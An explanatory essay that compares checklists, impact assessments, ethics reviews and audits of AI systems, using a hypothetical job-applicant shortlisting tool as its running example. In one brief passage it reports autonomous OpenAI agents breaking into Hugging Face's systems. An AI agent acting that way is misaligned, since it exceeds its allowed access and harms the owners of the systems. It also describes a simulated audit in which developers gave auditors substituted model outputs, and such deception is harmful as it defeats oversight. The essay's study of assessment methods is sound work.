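# Methods for assessing AI systems: checklists, audits and ethical review compared

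## What it means to assess an AI system

Assessing an AI system means using a structured procedure to judge whether the system or the organisation behind it is acceptable. Companies assess their own products and hire others to do it, while regulators, academics, journalists and campaign groups assess them from outside. The procedures range from a form that one employee fills in to tests that visiting researchers run at a developer's offices. They differ so much in what they can establish that a reader learns little from being told only that a system was assessed.

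A hypothetical employer receives 900 applications for a set of trainee posts. A tool bought from a software vendor scores every application and puts the 250 highest scorers on a shortlist for a recruiter. The other 650 applicants are rejected without anyone reading their applications. The vendor built the scoring model from the employer's records of whom it hired in earlier years. Someone has to judge whether this way of screening applicants is acceptable.

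Assessing an AI system requires first settling four things: what to examine, the criterion to hold it against (a rule, standard, principle or claim), who does the assessing, and what follows from a bad result. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) arrived at a similar breakdown in *Outsider Oversight* by comparing audit systems in finance, environmental protection, health care and other fields. Three of their five design features concern the assessor: independence, privileges such as access, and professional standards. The other two are the scope of the audit and what has to happen after the results.

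An assessment can cover the model, the deployed system, the organisation, or the effects on people. For the shortlisting tool, the model is the formula that turns an application into a score. The deployed system also includes the data fed into the formula, the cut-off at 250 and the recruiter at the end. Two organisations are involved, the vendor and the employer, each with its own way of testing software and handling complaints. The effects are what happens to the applicants, especially to the 650.

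An assessment that examines only one part of an AI system can miss a fault elsewhere in it. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) retells Cathy O'Neil's story of a woman with a competitive CV who could not get a job. A data-scraping program had confused her with someone of the same name and postcode and added an alleged criminal offence to her file. An assessor who tested only the scoring model, on clean records, would have found nothing wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for the general mistake of examining one part in isolation and treating the result as if it settled the risk of the whole system.

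The criterion matters as much, because the same tool can meet one criterion and fail another. An assessor might check the shortlist against the vendor's claim that high scorers make good employees, against discrimination law, or against the employer's published principles. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised 100 per cent accuracy across all demographic groups, using a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues point out that this figure did not address the legal actions over how the company had obtained its face images.

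An employer can easily commission an assessment without deciding what will follow from it. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) describes two cases with different outcomes. Amazon abandoned a potential hiring algorithm in 2018 after an internal review found that it discriminated against female applicants. HireVue, which sells applicant screening, had the audit firm ORCAA examine its product; critics then accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results and putting the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement. For the invented employer, the response could range from adding a note to a file to rereading all 650 rejected applications.

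### Four methods

A checklist is a fixed list of items that someone must, at least in principle, answer or confirm before work continues. The assessor, often a member of the team, usually checks the team's own preparation against the list. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023), a survey of assessment methods, traces checklists to engineering and manufacturing and notes their later use in aviation and medicine. Teams can use them to prompt discussion as well as to confirm that a task is done. The institute found that AI checklists offered little detail on how to weigh risks against each other.

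An impact assessment is a written forecast, usually made before deployment, of whom a system may affect and how. Its criterion is looser than those of the other methods because the team decides along the way which effects count as serious. Project teams mostly write these forecasts themselves, and a bad result leads to a plan for reducing the harm or, in principle, to a decision not to proceed. Some writers reserve "risk assessment" for forecasts that cover only harms and their likelihood, but the two procedures share most of their steps.

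In an ethics review, a panel deliberates on a proposed project and judges it by principles that its members must interpret. The panel can question the project and ask for changes, and it responds with advice, conditions or a refusal. West Midlands Police in England has such a panel, called the Data Ethics Committee.

An audit checks a system or organisation against a stated criterion, using evidence the auditor has examined. Mökander insists on a baseline fixed in advance and on an auditor who is operationally independent of those being audited, even when they work in the same company. These two features distinguish an audit from a forecast or a deliberation. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds that an effective external audit has to end in a determination, such as pass or fail, so that other people can act on it. An impact assessment can serve its purpose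 without one.

Applied to the shortlisting tool, the four methods would fill the four places roughly as follows.

| Method | Object | Criterion | Assessor | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | The employer's preparations for launch | The items on the list | The project manager | The launch waits for the missing item |
| Impact assessment | Likely effects on applicants | Harms the team agrees to treat as serious | The project team, perhaps after consulting applicants | A changed plan, or no launch |
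| Ethics review | The proposal to let software reject people | Principles, as the panel reads them | A committee from outside the project | Conditions or a refusal |
| Audit | Shortlists the tool has produced, and the records behind them | A stated rule, for instance on selection rates across groups | An auditor who has examined the evidence | A recorded failure, with consequences that depend on law or contract |

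Real schemes mix these approaches. Canadian government bodies must complete an online questionnaire, called an algorithmic impact assessment, with 48 questions about risk and 33 about mitigation. It is meant as a forecast but takes the form of a checklist. A process that the Ada Lovelace Institute designed for access to medical images in Britain's National Health Service starts with the research team's own forecast. The team then works through possible harms with patients in a workshop, and a data-access committee reads the result before deciding whether to release the images. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) instead makes risk assessment part of an audit of online platforms. Safety auditors in industry have long used both checklists and interviews.

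A scheme's label is therefore a poor guide to what it involves. The institute found no common vocabulary in the field and observed that some procedures presented as "sociotechnical audits" look more like impact assessments. Readers learn more about an unfamiliar scheme by checking how it fills the four places than by reading its title.

### Auditing the system and auditing the provider

Audits differ in what they examine. What Mökander calls technology-oriented audits examine a system's properties, typically by feeding it inputs and studying the outputs. Process-oriented audits examine the provider's governance, meaning how it trains staff, assembles data, tests for limitations before release and monitors the system afterwards.

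Input-output testing and process-oriented audits come from different traditions, which helps explain why, as Mökander complains, researchers in one seldom talk to those in the other. Input-output testing draws heavily on field experiments in social science. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés that were similar except for the name, and those with white-sounding names were 50 per cent more likely to get a callback. An auditor can test a tool that shortlists job applicants in the same way, by submitting matched applications. Process-oriented audits come from financial accounting and workplace safety, where inspectors compare what a business does with what its policies and the law require. According to safety engineers, most accidents with engineered systems stem from flawed requirements or handling errors rather than broken components, so safety auditors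 closely examine the organisation's working practices.

Output testing and governance audits cannot replace each other. Submitting matched job applications to a hiring tool might show that it marks down people with a gap in their employment, but not why. Reviewing the vendor's procedures might explain it, for example by finding unrepresentative training records or a test that nobody ran. But a vendor with excellent paperwork can still ship a bad model. Outsiders can often test outputs without the vendor's consent, while a governance audit requires documents and interviews that only the vendor can grant.

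Brundage and colleagues argue strongly for the organisational view in the case of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A model can do harm inside a company that never releases it, and no test of a public product would detect that harm.

The meaning of "audit" also varies. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for a check of outcomes and uses "assurance" for work that covers outcomes and the processes behind them. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" for both kinds of work. The wider usage is more convenient, provided that the auditor states each time what the audit covers.

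### Who counts as a third party

Authors use the phrase "third-party audit" in incompatible ways, though readers tend to take it as a sign of independence. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, apply "third party" only to assessors who have no contract with the developer; contractors are second parties and the developer's own staff are first parties. Costanza-Chock and colleagues make the same distinctions. Raji and colleagues instead define a third party as an ostensibly independent body engaged specifically to do the audit, and for them the work of journalists and academics, however valuable, does not conventionally count as an audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), a guide to American policy proposals, covers outside parties in general.

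The same assessment can be classified differently depending on the definition used. In 2018 Facebook hired the non-profit consultancy Business for Social Responsibility to assess the human rights effects of its business in Myanmar. Raji and colleagues cite this as an example of a third-party audit, but under Hartmann and colleagues' definition it is second-party work because Facebook hired the assessor.

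Companies have a financial incentive to exploit the ambiguity of the term "audit". The applicant-screening company pymetrics marketed a peer-reviewed study of its product as a "third-party audit". Researchers objected in an open letter that pymetrics had funded the study and that several of its employees were co-authors. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), the audited company pays for most of the algorithm audits called "third-party".

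Assessors are easier to distinguish when sorted by their relationship to the organisation whose system they assess. An in-house assessor is an employee of the organisation. A hired auditor is an outside firm or institute that the organisation chose or pays. An outside investigator is a researcher, journalist or campaign group working without a contract. Regulators are best treated as a separate group because their access rests on legal powers.

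Assessors with closer ties to the company that built a system can generally see more of it, but outsiders have less reason to trust their verdict. In-house assessors can read the code and talk to the engineers, but their employers rarely publish what they find. Outside investigators do publish, though often using only evidence they can gather without the company's help. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe a spectrum of set-ups for auditing AI models. At one end, a few evaluators embedded in the companies have significant access, and at the other, a large number of more independent auditors have little.

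That gap has remained even after a serious incident. In 2026, autonomous agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Whether or not the company pays them, investigators who work within limits it has accepted are closer to hired auditors than to outside investigators.

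### From principles to legal duties

In the late 2010s the field was mostly writing principles. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the engineering body IEEE and an expert group of the European Commission had all published guidance by 2019, and their lists converged on themes such as transparency, fairness and accountability. Engineers found the principles hard to apply, so tools followed. The Commission's group turned its principles into an assessment list in 2020, and *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022) lists six checklists and sixteen algorithmic assessments. Legal duties emerged over the same period. Canada's assessment requirement for public bodies applied to systems from April 2020, and New York City passed a law in 2021 on bias audits of hiring tools. The European Union now requires yearly independent audits of very large online platforms,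 and California has created a state registry for AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

### Five questions for comparing the methods

When a legislature makes an assessment compulsory, the method's weaknesses affect even people who did not choose it. Five questions reveal those weaknesses.

An assessor working through a checklist will catch a forgotten step more easily than a harm that nobody thought to list. Formal testing can also miss harms, and Mökander cites a study in which ordinary users identified harmful behaviour that such testing had not found.

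Auditors use the term inter-rater reliability for the extent to which different people reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. There is reason to expect it to be low in assessments of AI systems. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of how AI systems fit together with their surroundings, counted more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 distinct qualities. Over half of the documents did not specify who the auditor was.

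Assessment procedures can be compared by how easily the organisation being assessed can game them. The most common way is surface compliance, which means giving the answers a procedure asks for without doing what those answers are meant to show. Cruder deception is also possible. In one of their simulated audits, Goyal and colleagues had developers answer some of the auditor's queries with the model's response to a different input, then measured how well the auditor could detect this. A vendor under pressure could similarly show the auditor a better-behaved version of the shortlisting tool.

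Assessing an AI system takes money and the time of people with rare skills. Brundage and colleagues expect an audit to need more of both when it has to provide more confidence, because the auditor takes less on trust and checks more directly. Even a cheap procedure can waste effort and, worse, leave people feeling safer than they are, as happens when safety audits turn into box-ticking.

The last question is whether the method changes decisions. This matters most to the applicants, but for a long time hardly anyone had gathered evidence on it. Mökander's 2023 literature review found little empirical research behind the claims for or against AI auditing. Three years later, over 66 per cent of the audits in the *Weakest Link* review were still concepts or proposals. For the shortlisting tool, a method changes decisions if any of the 650 gets a different answer, or if the employer changes the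 tool or stops using it.

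## Safety and ethics checklists

A checklist has five parts: the items, the permitted answers, the required evidence, the person who signs it, and what happens after a "no". People who write AI checklists put most of their effort into the items, but the other four parts largely determine whether anyone has to act on those items.

The hypothetical employer's launch form might contain the item "Has someone compared the shortlisting tool's selection rates for men and women?" If a tick is enough, the project manager can rely on a remark from the vendor's sales staff. If the form also requires the figures, somebody has to calculate them. Requiring a named signature gives the signer a reason to check the figures, because that person may have to answer for them later. Keeping the tool switched off until someone signs protects applicants, but it also gives a busy team a motive to write "yes", because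 a "no" would delay the launch.

The wording of a checklist question affects how easily an outsider can verify the answer. If the question is "Did you test?", the outsider can ask to see the test, but an answer to "Did you consider?" is hard to verify. A "not applicable" option causes a similar problem, since people can use it to get past a question without doing the work or admitting that they skipped it.

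### ALTAI and Microsoft's fairness checklist

Two AI checklists from 2020 fill these five parts quite differently. One is *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission set up in 2018. The group sorted its questions under seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, the well-being of society and the environment, and accountability. According to *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, an article about AI in hospitals, the list has 63 questions.

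Most of the questions begin "Did you" or "Could the AI system", so they call for a yes or no answer. Some concern actions that leave a record, such as whether the organisation keeps logs of the system's decisions. Others concern only whether the organisation considered doing something, such as setting up an ethics review board. A company that briefly considered a board and then dropped the idea can truthfully answer yes.

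The expert group recommends that a team including developers, lawyers, procurement officers, managers and the staff who will work with the system fill in the list. Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023), in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, reviewed the online version, which takes multiple-choice or typed answers and produces a spider diagram with a score for each requirement. They found that users cannot see how much each question counts towards the score, or what the tool does with typed answers. The expert group also wants organisations to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they start, but Radclyffe and colleagues point out that skipping this step, or doing badly in it, has no significant effect on the result.

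The Insight Centre's *How to complete ALTAI* tells users of the online tool that only they can see their results. Nobody signs the completed list, and a low score does not stop a project. The expert group states that it does not guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the seven requirements. The tool also does not always give advice where scores are lower. In *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0*, a project team reports lower scores for human oversight and societal well-being, but the tool gave no recommendations for either. *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* reports that partners in a project called SHAPES considered the tool reliable and easy to use, though they were scoring their own work.

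Microsoft's *AI Fairness Checklist* (Madaio et al.) covers only fairness and consists almost entirely of instructions rather than questions. It divides a product's life into six stages: envision, define, prototype, build, launch and evolve. For each stage, it lists meetings in which a team could do the work, such as design reviews or go/no-go discussions. The first stage includes considering whether the system should exist at all, and whom it will give power to or take power from. Teams have to define their own fairness criteria, decide how much deviation they will accept, and later test the system against both.

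Throughout the checklist, if a team cannot reduce a harm, it should document why, make contingency plans and "consider aborting development". After launch, it should consider withdrawing the system instead. The list has no pass mark or space for a signature, and teams may delete items that do not fit their product.

| Part | ALTAI | Microsoft's checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Questions under seven requirements | Instructions for six stages of development, all on fairness |
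| Permitted answers | Multiple choice or typed text in the online tool | None prescribed |
| Evidence | None that anyone else has to see | The team's own records of harms, data and trade-offs |
| Person who signs | Nobody | Nobody, though teams should take sensitive uses to leadership |
| After a bad answer | A lower score and perhaps a recommendation | Revise the system, or explain why not and consider stopping |

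ALTAI covers far more ground, but Microsoft's list is much harder to complete without thinking because its items can't be answered with "yes". With either list, the people who want to launch still make the decision. Unless an organisation adds its own signatory and stopping rule, either list is a guide to good practice that nobody is obliged to follow.

### How 48 practitioners shaped the fairness list

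The fears of its likely users helped shape Microsoft's checklist. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) starts from the problems with earlier checklists written without the people who had to use them. Airline pilots had misused pre-flight checklists, with catastrophic results, and surgeons had at first refused to use surgical ones. The researchers therefore recruited 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, who worked on 37 products, services or consulting projects. More than half were product managers, data scientists or machine-learning engineers.

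The work began with 14 interviews about how teams were dealing with fairness. The interviewers showed participants a surgical checklist but no AI checklist, to avoid steering them. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and some of their colleagues drafted a first version of the AI fairness checklist from existing lists and earlier research. In two rounds of workshops, 38 participants then reviewed the draft. They stuck notes beside items they wanted to change and coloured dots on items their team would find especially easy or hard. Between the rounds, the researchers revised the list and drew storyboards of teams using it well and badly, which they showed to the second group.

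Participants described fairness work that depended on luck and volunteers. Engineers noticed a problem by chance, or colleagues who happened to sit near each other got talking. Several said that raising a problem hurt a person's standing with colleagues. One said that without a set time for objections, you could only raise them "by being this annoying squeaky wheel". Others worried about promotion. One recalled a panel where senior staff told a room full of junior designers to do the ethical thing and not worry about their careers. The participant thought this was easy for senior people to say.

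Participants hoped that a formal checklist would change this. If the process required somebody to bring up fairness, colleagues would no longer see the person who did so as a troublemaker. Several compared it to the "big red button" of software security, which lets staff halt a release. Participants also expected that making fairness work an official task would get it time and money that good intentions had not. Some had seen this happen with accessibility for people with disabilities. Teams at first shipped products despite known accessibility problems, but later refused to.

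Participants mainly feared box-ticking. One remembered colleagues who had worked through a security checklist and then wrongly believed that their software was secure. Another thought that product managers were rewarded for appearing to do the right thing. Several worried that teams could hit numerical targets without making anything fairer. The researchers therefore left out thresholds and used words such as "scrutinize". This keeps teams from gaming a threshold, but it also removes a clear way to tell when a team has fallen short.

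Participants considered two kinds of item especially hard: consulting the various groups a system affects and monitoring fairness after launch. Most thought they lacked the resources for the consultation. Many teams tracked revenue, speed and user numbers after launch but not fairness, even where they had tested for it beforehand. The researchers kept both kinds in the checklist, hoping that teams could use them to press their organisations for change.

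The study is good evidence of what practitioners wanted and feared, but it does not show that the checklist works, because participants only imagined using it. Madaio and colleagues planned trials with working teams but had not yet run them. They also recruited through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, which probably drew in people who already cared about fairness. A later study, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, looked at how practitioners adapt the checklist, on the grounds that general-purpose resources are often not specific enough for a particular task.

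### How checklists help and how they fail

Most simply, checklists help people remember what to do. Pilots and surgeons know the steps, but use checklists to avoid missing one when they are tired or distracted. These reminders work best when people have long agreed on the right action. This is true of many AI tasks, such as telling applicants that software will score them, or keeping a log of the scores.

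A checklist can also make a team pause. Medical researchers use the term "pause points" for moments when a team stops anyway and can go through the items without much disruption. Microsoft's list applies this idea by attaching its items to existing meetings. ALTAI is organized by principle rather than by schedule, so its users have to work out when each question becomes urgent. If they first ask about training data in the week of the launch, any problem they find will be very hard to fix.

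The 48 practitioners cared most about having permission to speak up, and research in hospitals offers some support for this benefit. Madaio and colleagues cite research in which nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns after surgical checklists were introduced, and surgeons were more likely to listen to them. Structural engineers go further and use checklists to confirm that the people responsible for a building have met and discussed its risks, many of which nobody could have listed in advance. Madaio and colleagues consider this the best model for AI, but concede that there is little research on whether the engineers' checklists work.

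Checklists can miss hazards that they don't list. In Mökander's account, for example, an applicant's file included a namesake's alleged offence. ALTAI includes a question about checking the quality of input data, and the expert group suggests automated checks for missing values, gaps and wrong formats. A stranger's criminal record could pass most of these checks if it were complete and correctly formatted, so a team that ran them could answer "yes" in good faith and the applicant would still be rejected.

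People can comply superficially with a checklist even in good faith. Investigators who studied airline crashes of the 1980s found that pilots had missed critical actions because they skipped or combined items they thought another check already covered. Madaio and colleagues report the investigators' conclusion that the written list was only the "outer shell" of the problem, and that the airline's habits and procedures determined how crews used it. The temptation to take such shortcuts is stronger with ethics checklists, because no immediate accident exposes a careless answer.

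Yes-or-no items can also hide conflicts between values. To find out whether the shortlisting tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, the employer needs to know applicants' ethnicity. ALTAI has one item on measuring fairness with numbers and another on collecting as little sensitive personal data as possible. Someone has to decide how much data to collect, who may see it and when to delete it, but ticking both items doesn't record that decision. The expert group was aware of such conflicts and added a question on whether the organisation documents them and explains its trade-offs, but this too is a yes-or-no question about whether a process exists.

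### The reply that a list can start a debate

In *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) defend the use of checklists, provided that they open discussion instead of closing it. They agree with critics that no fixed set of questions can replace judgement, and that people who complete a list may believe they have thereby met the requirement. Their training framework for engineers, ethics committee members, policymakers and students includes a checklist based on ALTAI's seven requirements. They deliberately left it incomplete because it is meant to help people work out where to begin.

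The group activities around the checklist matter more than the checklist itself. Participants work in groups of up to seven on an invented project. In one exercise, a self-driving taxi collecting a patient from hospital blocks an ambulance, and a remote operator takes two minutes to move it. Each group uses the checklist to find ethical issues, picks out the most serious, and decides which of the seven requirements each one falls under. It then chooses up to eight technical or organisational remedies from a long menu. The groups explain their choices to each other and look for remedies that conflict, such as audit logs that improve accountability but reduce privacy.

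The limit of eight remedies was useful because it made participants argue about priorities. Without it, they tended to select dozens, as if more were better. Prégent and Grinbaum also let participants conclude that a system should be restricted or abandoned, as long as they explain why the available remedies would not be enough.

About 430 people, including 277 engineering students in France, tried the framework in eleven pilot sessions between April and October 2026. Participants with a legal background quickly turned to privacy and discrimination, while many engineers started with technical robustness and sometimes focused on one technical fault and neglected everything else. Some groups agreed after comparing their reasoning, but others never did. Prégent and Grinbaum consider this normal and advise trainers to leave disagreements unresolved.

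That advice is sensible in a classroom, but it is less useful to an employer who must soon decide whether to use a shortlisting tool, because two teams with the same list could identify different hazards. The pilots also do not show whether participants got better at handling ethical problems, since Prégent and Grinbaum kept feedback informal and did not measure learning outcomes. They do show that people can use a list in a real debate when they have 90 minutes, a trained facilitator and other groups to challenge them. A company that adopted only the list would be relying on a component that its designers say is insufficient by itself.

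### What happened in surgery

Surgeons can test a checklist by counting deaths and complications before and after its introduction, a kind of test that AI developers so far cannot run. The best-known study is *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), by Haynes, Weiser and colleagues. They followed patients in eight hospitals in eight cities, including Seattle, London, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. The hospitals introduced a 19-item list from the World Health Organization (WHO), and surgical teams went through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient left the operating room.

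The researchers compared 3,733 patients treated before hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the complication rate from 11 to 7 per cent. These were surprisingly large improvements for such a cheap measure, and they did much to make checklists attractive in other fields.

Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied the effects of surgical safety checklists after a government required them across a whole health system. They used administrative records from 101 hospitals, covering 109,341 operations in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist and 106,370 in the three months after. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant.

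One explanation is that Ontario's hospitals had less room for improvement, since their death rate before the checklist was already lower than the rate the eight hospitals reached with it. Another is that the checklist was introduced differently. The eight hospitals had chosen to take part, and local teams trained the staff and observed their work. Ontario's hospitals were told to use the checklist and received no standard programme of team training with it.

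Some of the difference may be due to teams ticking off checklist items without properly carrying them out. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time, and found that the share of patients who received all six rose from about 34 to 57 per cent, so many still missed at least one even with researchers present. Ontario's hospitals reported to the government that they used the checklist in nearly every operation, but the administrative records could not show whether teams had talked through the items or a nurse had ticked them afterwards.

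The eight-hospital study may also have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group of hospitals that did not use the list, so other improvements during the same months, or the effect of being watched, could have contributed. The Ontario study had no such group either. Its margin of error is compatible with a worthwhile fall of up to a fifth in the odds of death, but not with the near-halving that the earlier study found. The studies suggest that a surgical checklist can help where staff really use it, but that ordering hospitals to adopt one does not guarantee this.

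AI developers should apply these results with care. Whether a patient received antibiotics has a definite answer, and the consequences of an omission appear within weeks. If the shortlisting tool wrongly rejects an applicant, though, the applicant and the employer will probably never find out.

### What happened in computing

No comparable before-and-after study exists for any of the prominent AI checklists. The nearest experiment, *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018), tested a code of ethics with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a professional body, and its code is meant to guide decisions in computing.

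Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone faced the same 11 scenarios, most of them drawn from dilemmas that programmers had posted on an online forum. One scenario, based on the Volkswagen scandal, concerned software that cheats in an emissions test. For each scenario, participants chose between two actions or said that they were unsure.

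The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 scenarios, for students or for professionals. In some scenarios there was little room for improvement. Only one of the 63 students would have downloaded company source code to a personal drive, and that student was in the group without the code. A news story may have had more effect. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen affair afterwards was willing to write the cheating software, but some of their classmates were. The researchers did not assign that knowledge at random, so the students who followed the news may have differed in other ways.

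McNamara and colleagues gave participants a text to read, not a checklist to answer with colleagues at a meeting. The comparison group had also been told about strong ethical standards, and the groups were so small that the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect. The result is a reason not to expect much from telling developers what is right, but it leaves open whether a checklist that interrupts their work would do better.

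The largest body of evidence on how people fill in an AI ethics checklist comes from researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with language. Authors who submit papers to EMNLP, a major conference in the field, must complete a form of 23 questions by answering "yes", "no" or "not applicable". Five of the questions are headings, such as whether the authors used human annotators, and the other 18 cover details. If authors answer "yes" to a detailed question, they must point to the relevant section of the paper, and if they answer "no", they must explain why. So unlike ALTAI, the form requires some evidence. In 2025 the conference published the completed checklists for the papers it accepted.

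Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, collected all 3,214 completed checklists, containing 73,922 responses. The checklists came from 1,809 papers in the main track and 1,405 in "Findings", a second track for work with a narrower contribution or less exhaustive testing. Jinnath and Zhao used software, including a language model, to read the forms, and found three errors when they checked 71 papers by hand.

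In the main track, 44.9 per cent of the explanations for a "no" were either empty or "poor", which means ten words or fewer. The length test is crude, since an example explanation in Jinnath and Zhao's own appendix, "The artifacts are used with their original license", has eight words and would count as poor. Blank explanations are harder to excuse. Of the authors who answered "no" to the compulsory question on whether the paper discusses potential risks, 17.1 per cent left the explanation empty, compared with 3.1 per cent for the question about the use of AI assistants.

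The main finding is that 53 per cent of authors dismissed the risks or social impacts of their work. That figure probably combines authors who answered "no" with those who answered "not applicable". Jinnath and Zhao analysed only 223 "no" answers to the risk question in the main track, explained or unexplained, which is about 12 per cent of its papers, so most of the 53 per cent seem to have ticked "not applicable". That answer may be justified for some papers, such as those reporting a narrow technical result. But the form requires every author to answer the question, and it is hard to believe that half the papers at a leading AI conference raise no risk worth mentioning.

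Some authors also contradicted themselves, answering "no" to a heading question, such as whether they had used or created any data, code or models, and then "yes" to a detailed question beneath it. Jinnath and Zhao's abstract gives the share of checklists with such contradictions as 6 per cent, but their detailed count for the main track is 281 of 1,809, or 15.5 per cent. Either figure suggests that many authors filled in the form without reading it through. Jinnath and Zhao recommend software that disables the detailed questions after a "no", which would prevent these contradictions.

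A "yes" answer was not always informative either. In 132 main-track checklists, authors repeatedly cited the same few sections, in the worst case with more than 40 references to fewer than five sections. Some cited their "Limitations" section as a discussion of risks when it covered only technical shortcomings. A reviewer would have to reread much of the paper to verify such answers. Authors may also have had a reason to prefer "yes". Jinnath and Zhao cite an earlier study of 10,405 submissions in which papers with more "yes" answers were accepted more often, though better papers may have earned more of them.

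These findings are strong evidence of surface compliance, even though authors apparently knew that the conference would publish their answers. They don't show that the checklist failed, because every paper in the collection had one and there is no group of similar papers without it for comparison. Perhaps even fewer authors would have discussed risks without it. The collection also excludes rejected papers, and it contains what authors wrote on a form, which may be better or worse than what they did in their research. Jinnath and Zhao propose a minimum word count for explanations. That would eliminate blank answers, but authors with nothing to say could meet it with filler.

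### Checklists and the shortlisting tool

A careful project manager using ALTAI would catch several faults in the employer's plan before launch. Nobody has told the 900 applicants that software will score them, and the list includes a question about that. Another question covers relying too heavily on a system, which applies to a recruiter who sees 250 names and never looks at the other 650. The manager would also notice that rejected applicants cannot challenge the result, and that nobody has checked whether people who use screen readers can complete the application form. These are oversights that take little work to correct once someone notices them.

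The training data is a harder case. ALTAI contains a question on whether the team considered how representative the data is. The vendor built its model from the employer's own hiring records, so it could truthfully answer that the data represents the employer's past hiring very well. If earlier managers tended to pass over people who had taken time off to raise children, the data would reflect that too. Microsoft's list would bring a team closer to the problem, because the team has to consider which groups matter in this setting, ask members of those groups what worries them, and test the tool against fairness criteria it has written down. A hurried team could still consider only sex and ethnicity and overlook career breaks.

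Neither list has an item on the cut-off at 250. The applicant in 251st place may have scored only slightly lower than the one in 250th, and whether that is an acceptable reason to reject someone's application unread depends on how much the scores mean. A team might reach that question when considering whether the system should exist, if someone raises it and the product manager is willing to listen.

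The employer could improve its chances by attaching the selection figures to the form, naming a manager outside the project who must sign it, and keeping the tool switched off until that manager does. It would still rely on the team's own account of which applicants the tool might harm.

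## Impact assessments

Unlike a checklist, an impact assessment leaves the team to identify the hazards itself. This makes it better for catching unfamiliar harms, but also gives the team more freedom to leave things out.

Impact assessments came to AI from fields such as environmental protection and human rights. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 38 distinct methods by 2021, and UNESCO has since added an "ethical impact assessment". The methods vary widely in topic and format but involve broadly similar work.

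### From description to decision

The team begins by describing the system, the data it uses and the decision it feeds into. The description has to cover a particular use, because the same scoring model could rank people for a job or for a free evening class, and a mistake over a job would harm them far more.

Next, the team lists everyone the system could affect. People who never use the software are easier to forget than its users. The practitioners Bogucka and colleagues consulted struggled to define effects on anyone beyond direct users.

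For each group, the team forecasts harms and benefits, then rates each harm for likelihood and severity, often as low, medium or high. Severity usually depends on how badly the harm affects each person, how many people it affects and whether it is reversible. Teams should keep the two ratings separate, because showing only their product can give a rare but ruinous error the same score as a common nuisance. Teams also seldom have good data on likelihood before launch.

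The team then chooses mitigations, such as a human check or a route of appeal, and considers what risk would remain. Someone decides whether to go ahead, change the plan or stop. Publishing the assessment lets outsiders see the reasons for the decision. Repeating it after launch, or when the use changes, lets the team compare its forecasts with what happened. Teams are most tempted to skip these later steps, because by then they have permission to run the system.

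### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for each system that makes or supports administrative decisions about the public. The assessment expresses the system's predicted impact as a number. The current version, set out in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, more than the version the Ada Lovelace Institute described.

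The raw impact score is the sum of the points from the risk questions, up to 169. Questions about data account for up to 55 of these points, and a section on impacts, including effects on rights, health and income, for up to 52. The mitigation questions are scored separately, up to 77 points. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points deducts 15 per cent from its raw score, while others deduct nothing. The result, as a percentage of the maximum raw score, determines the impact level: Level I up to 25 per cent, Level II up to 50, Level III up to 75 and Level IV above that.

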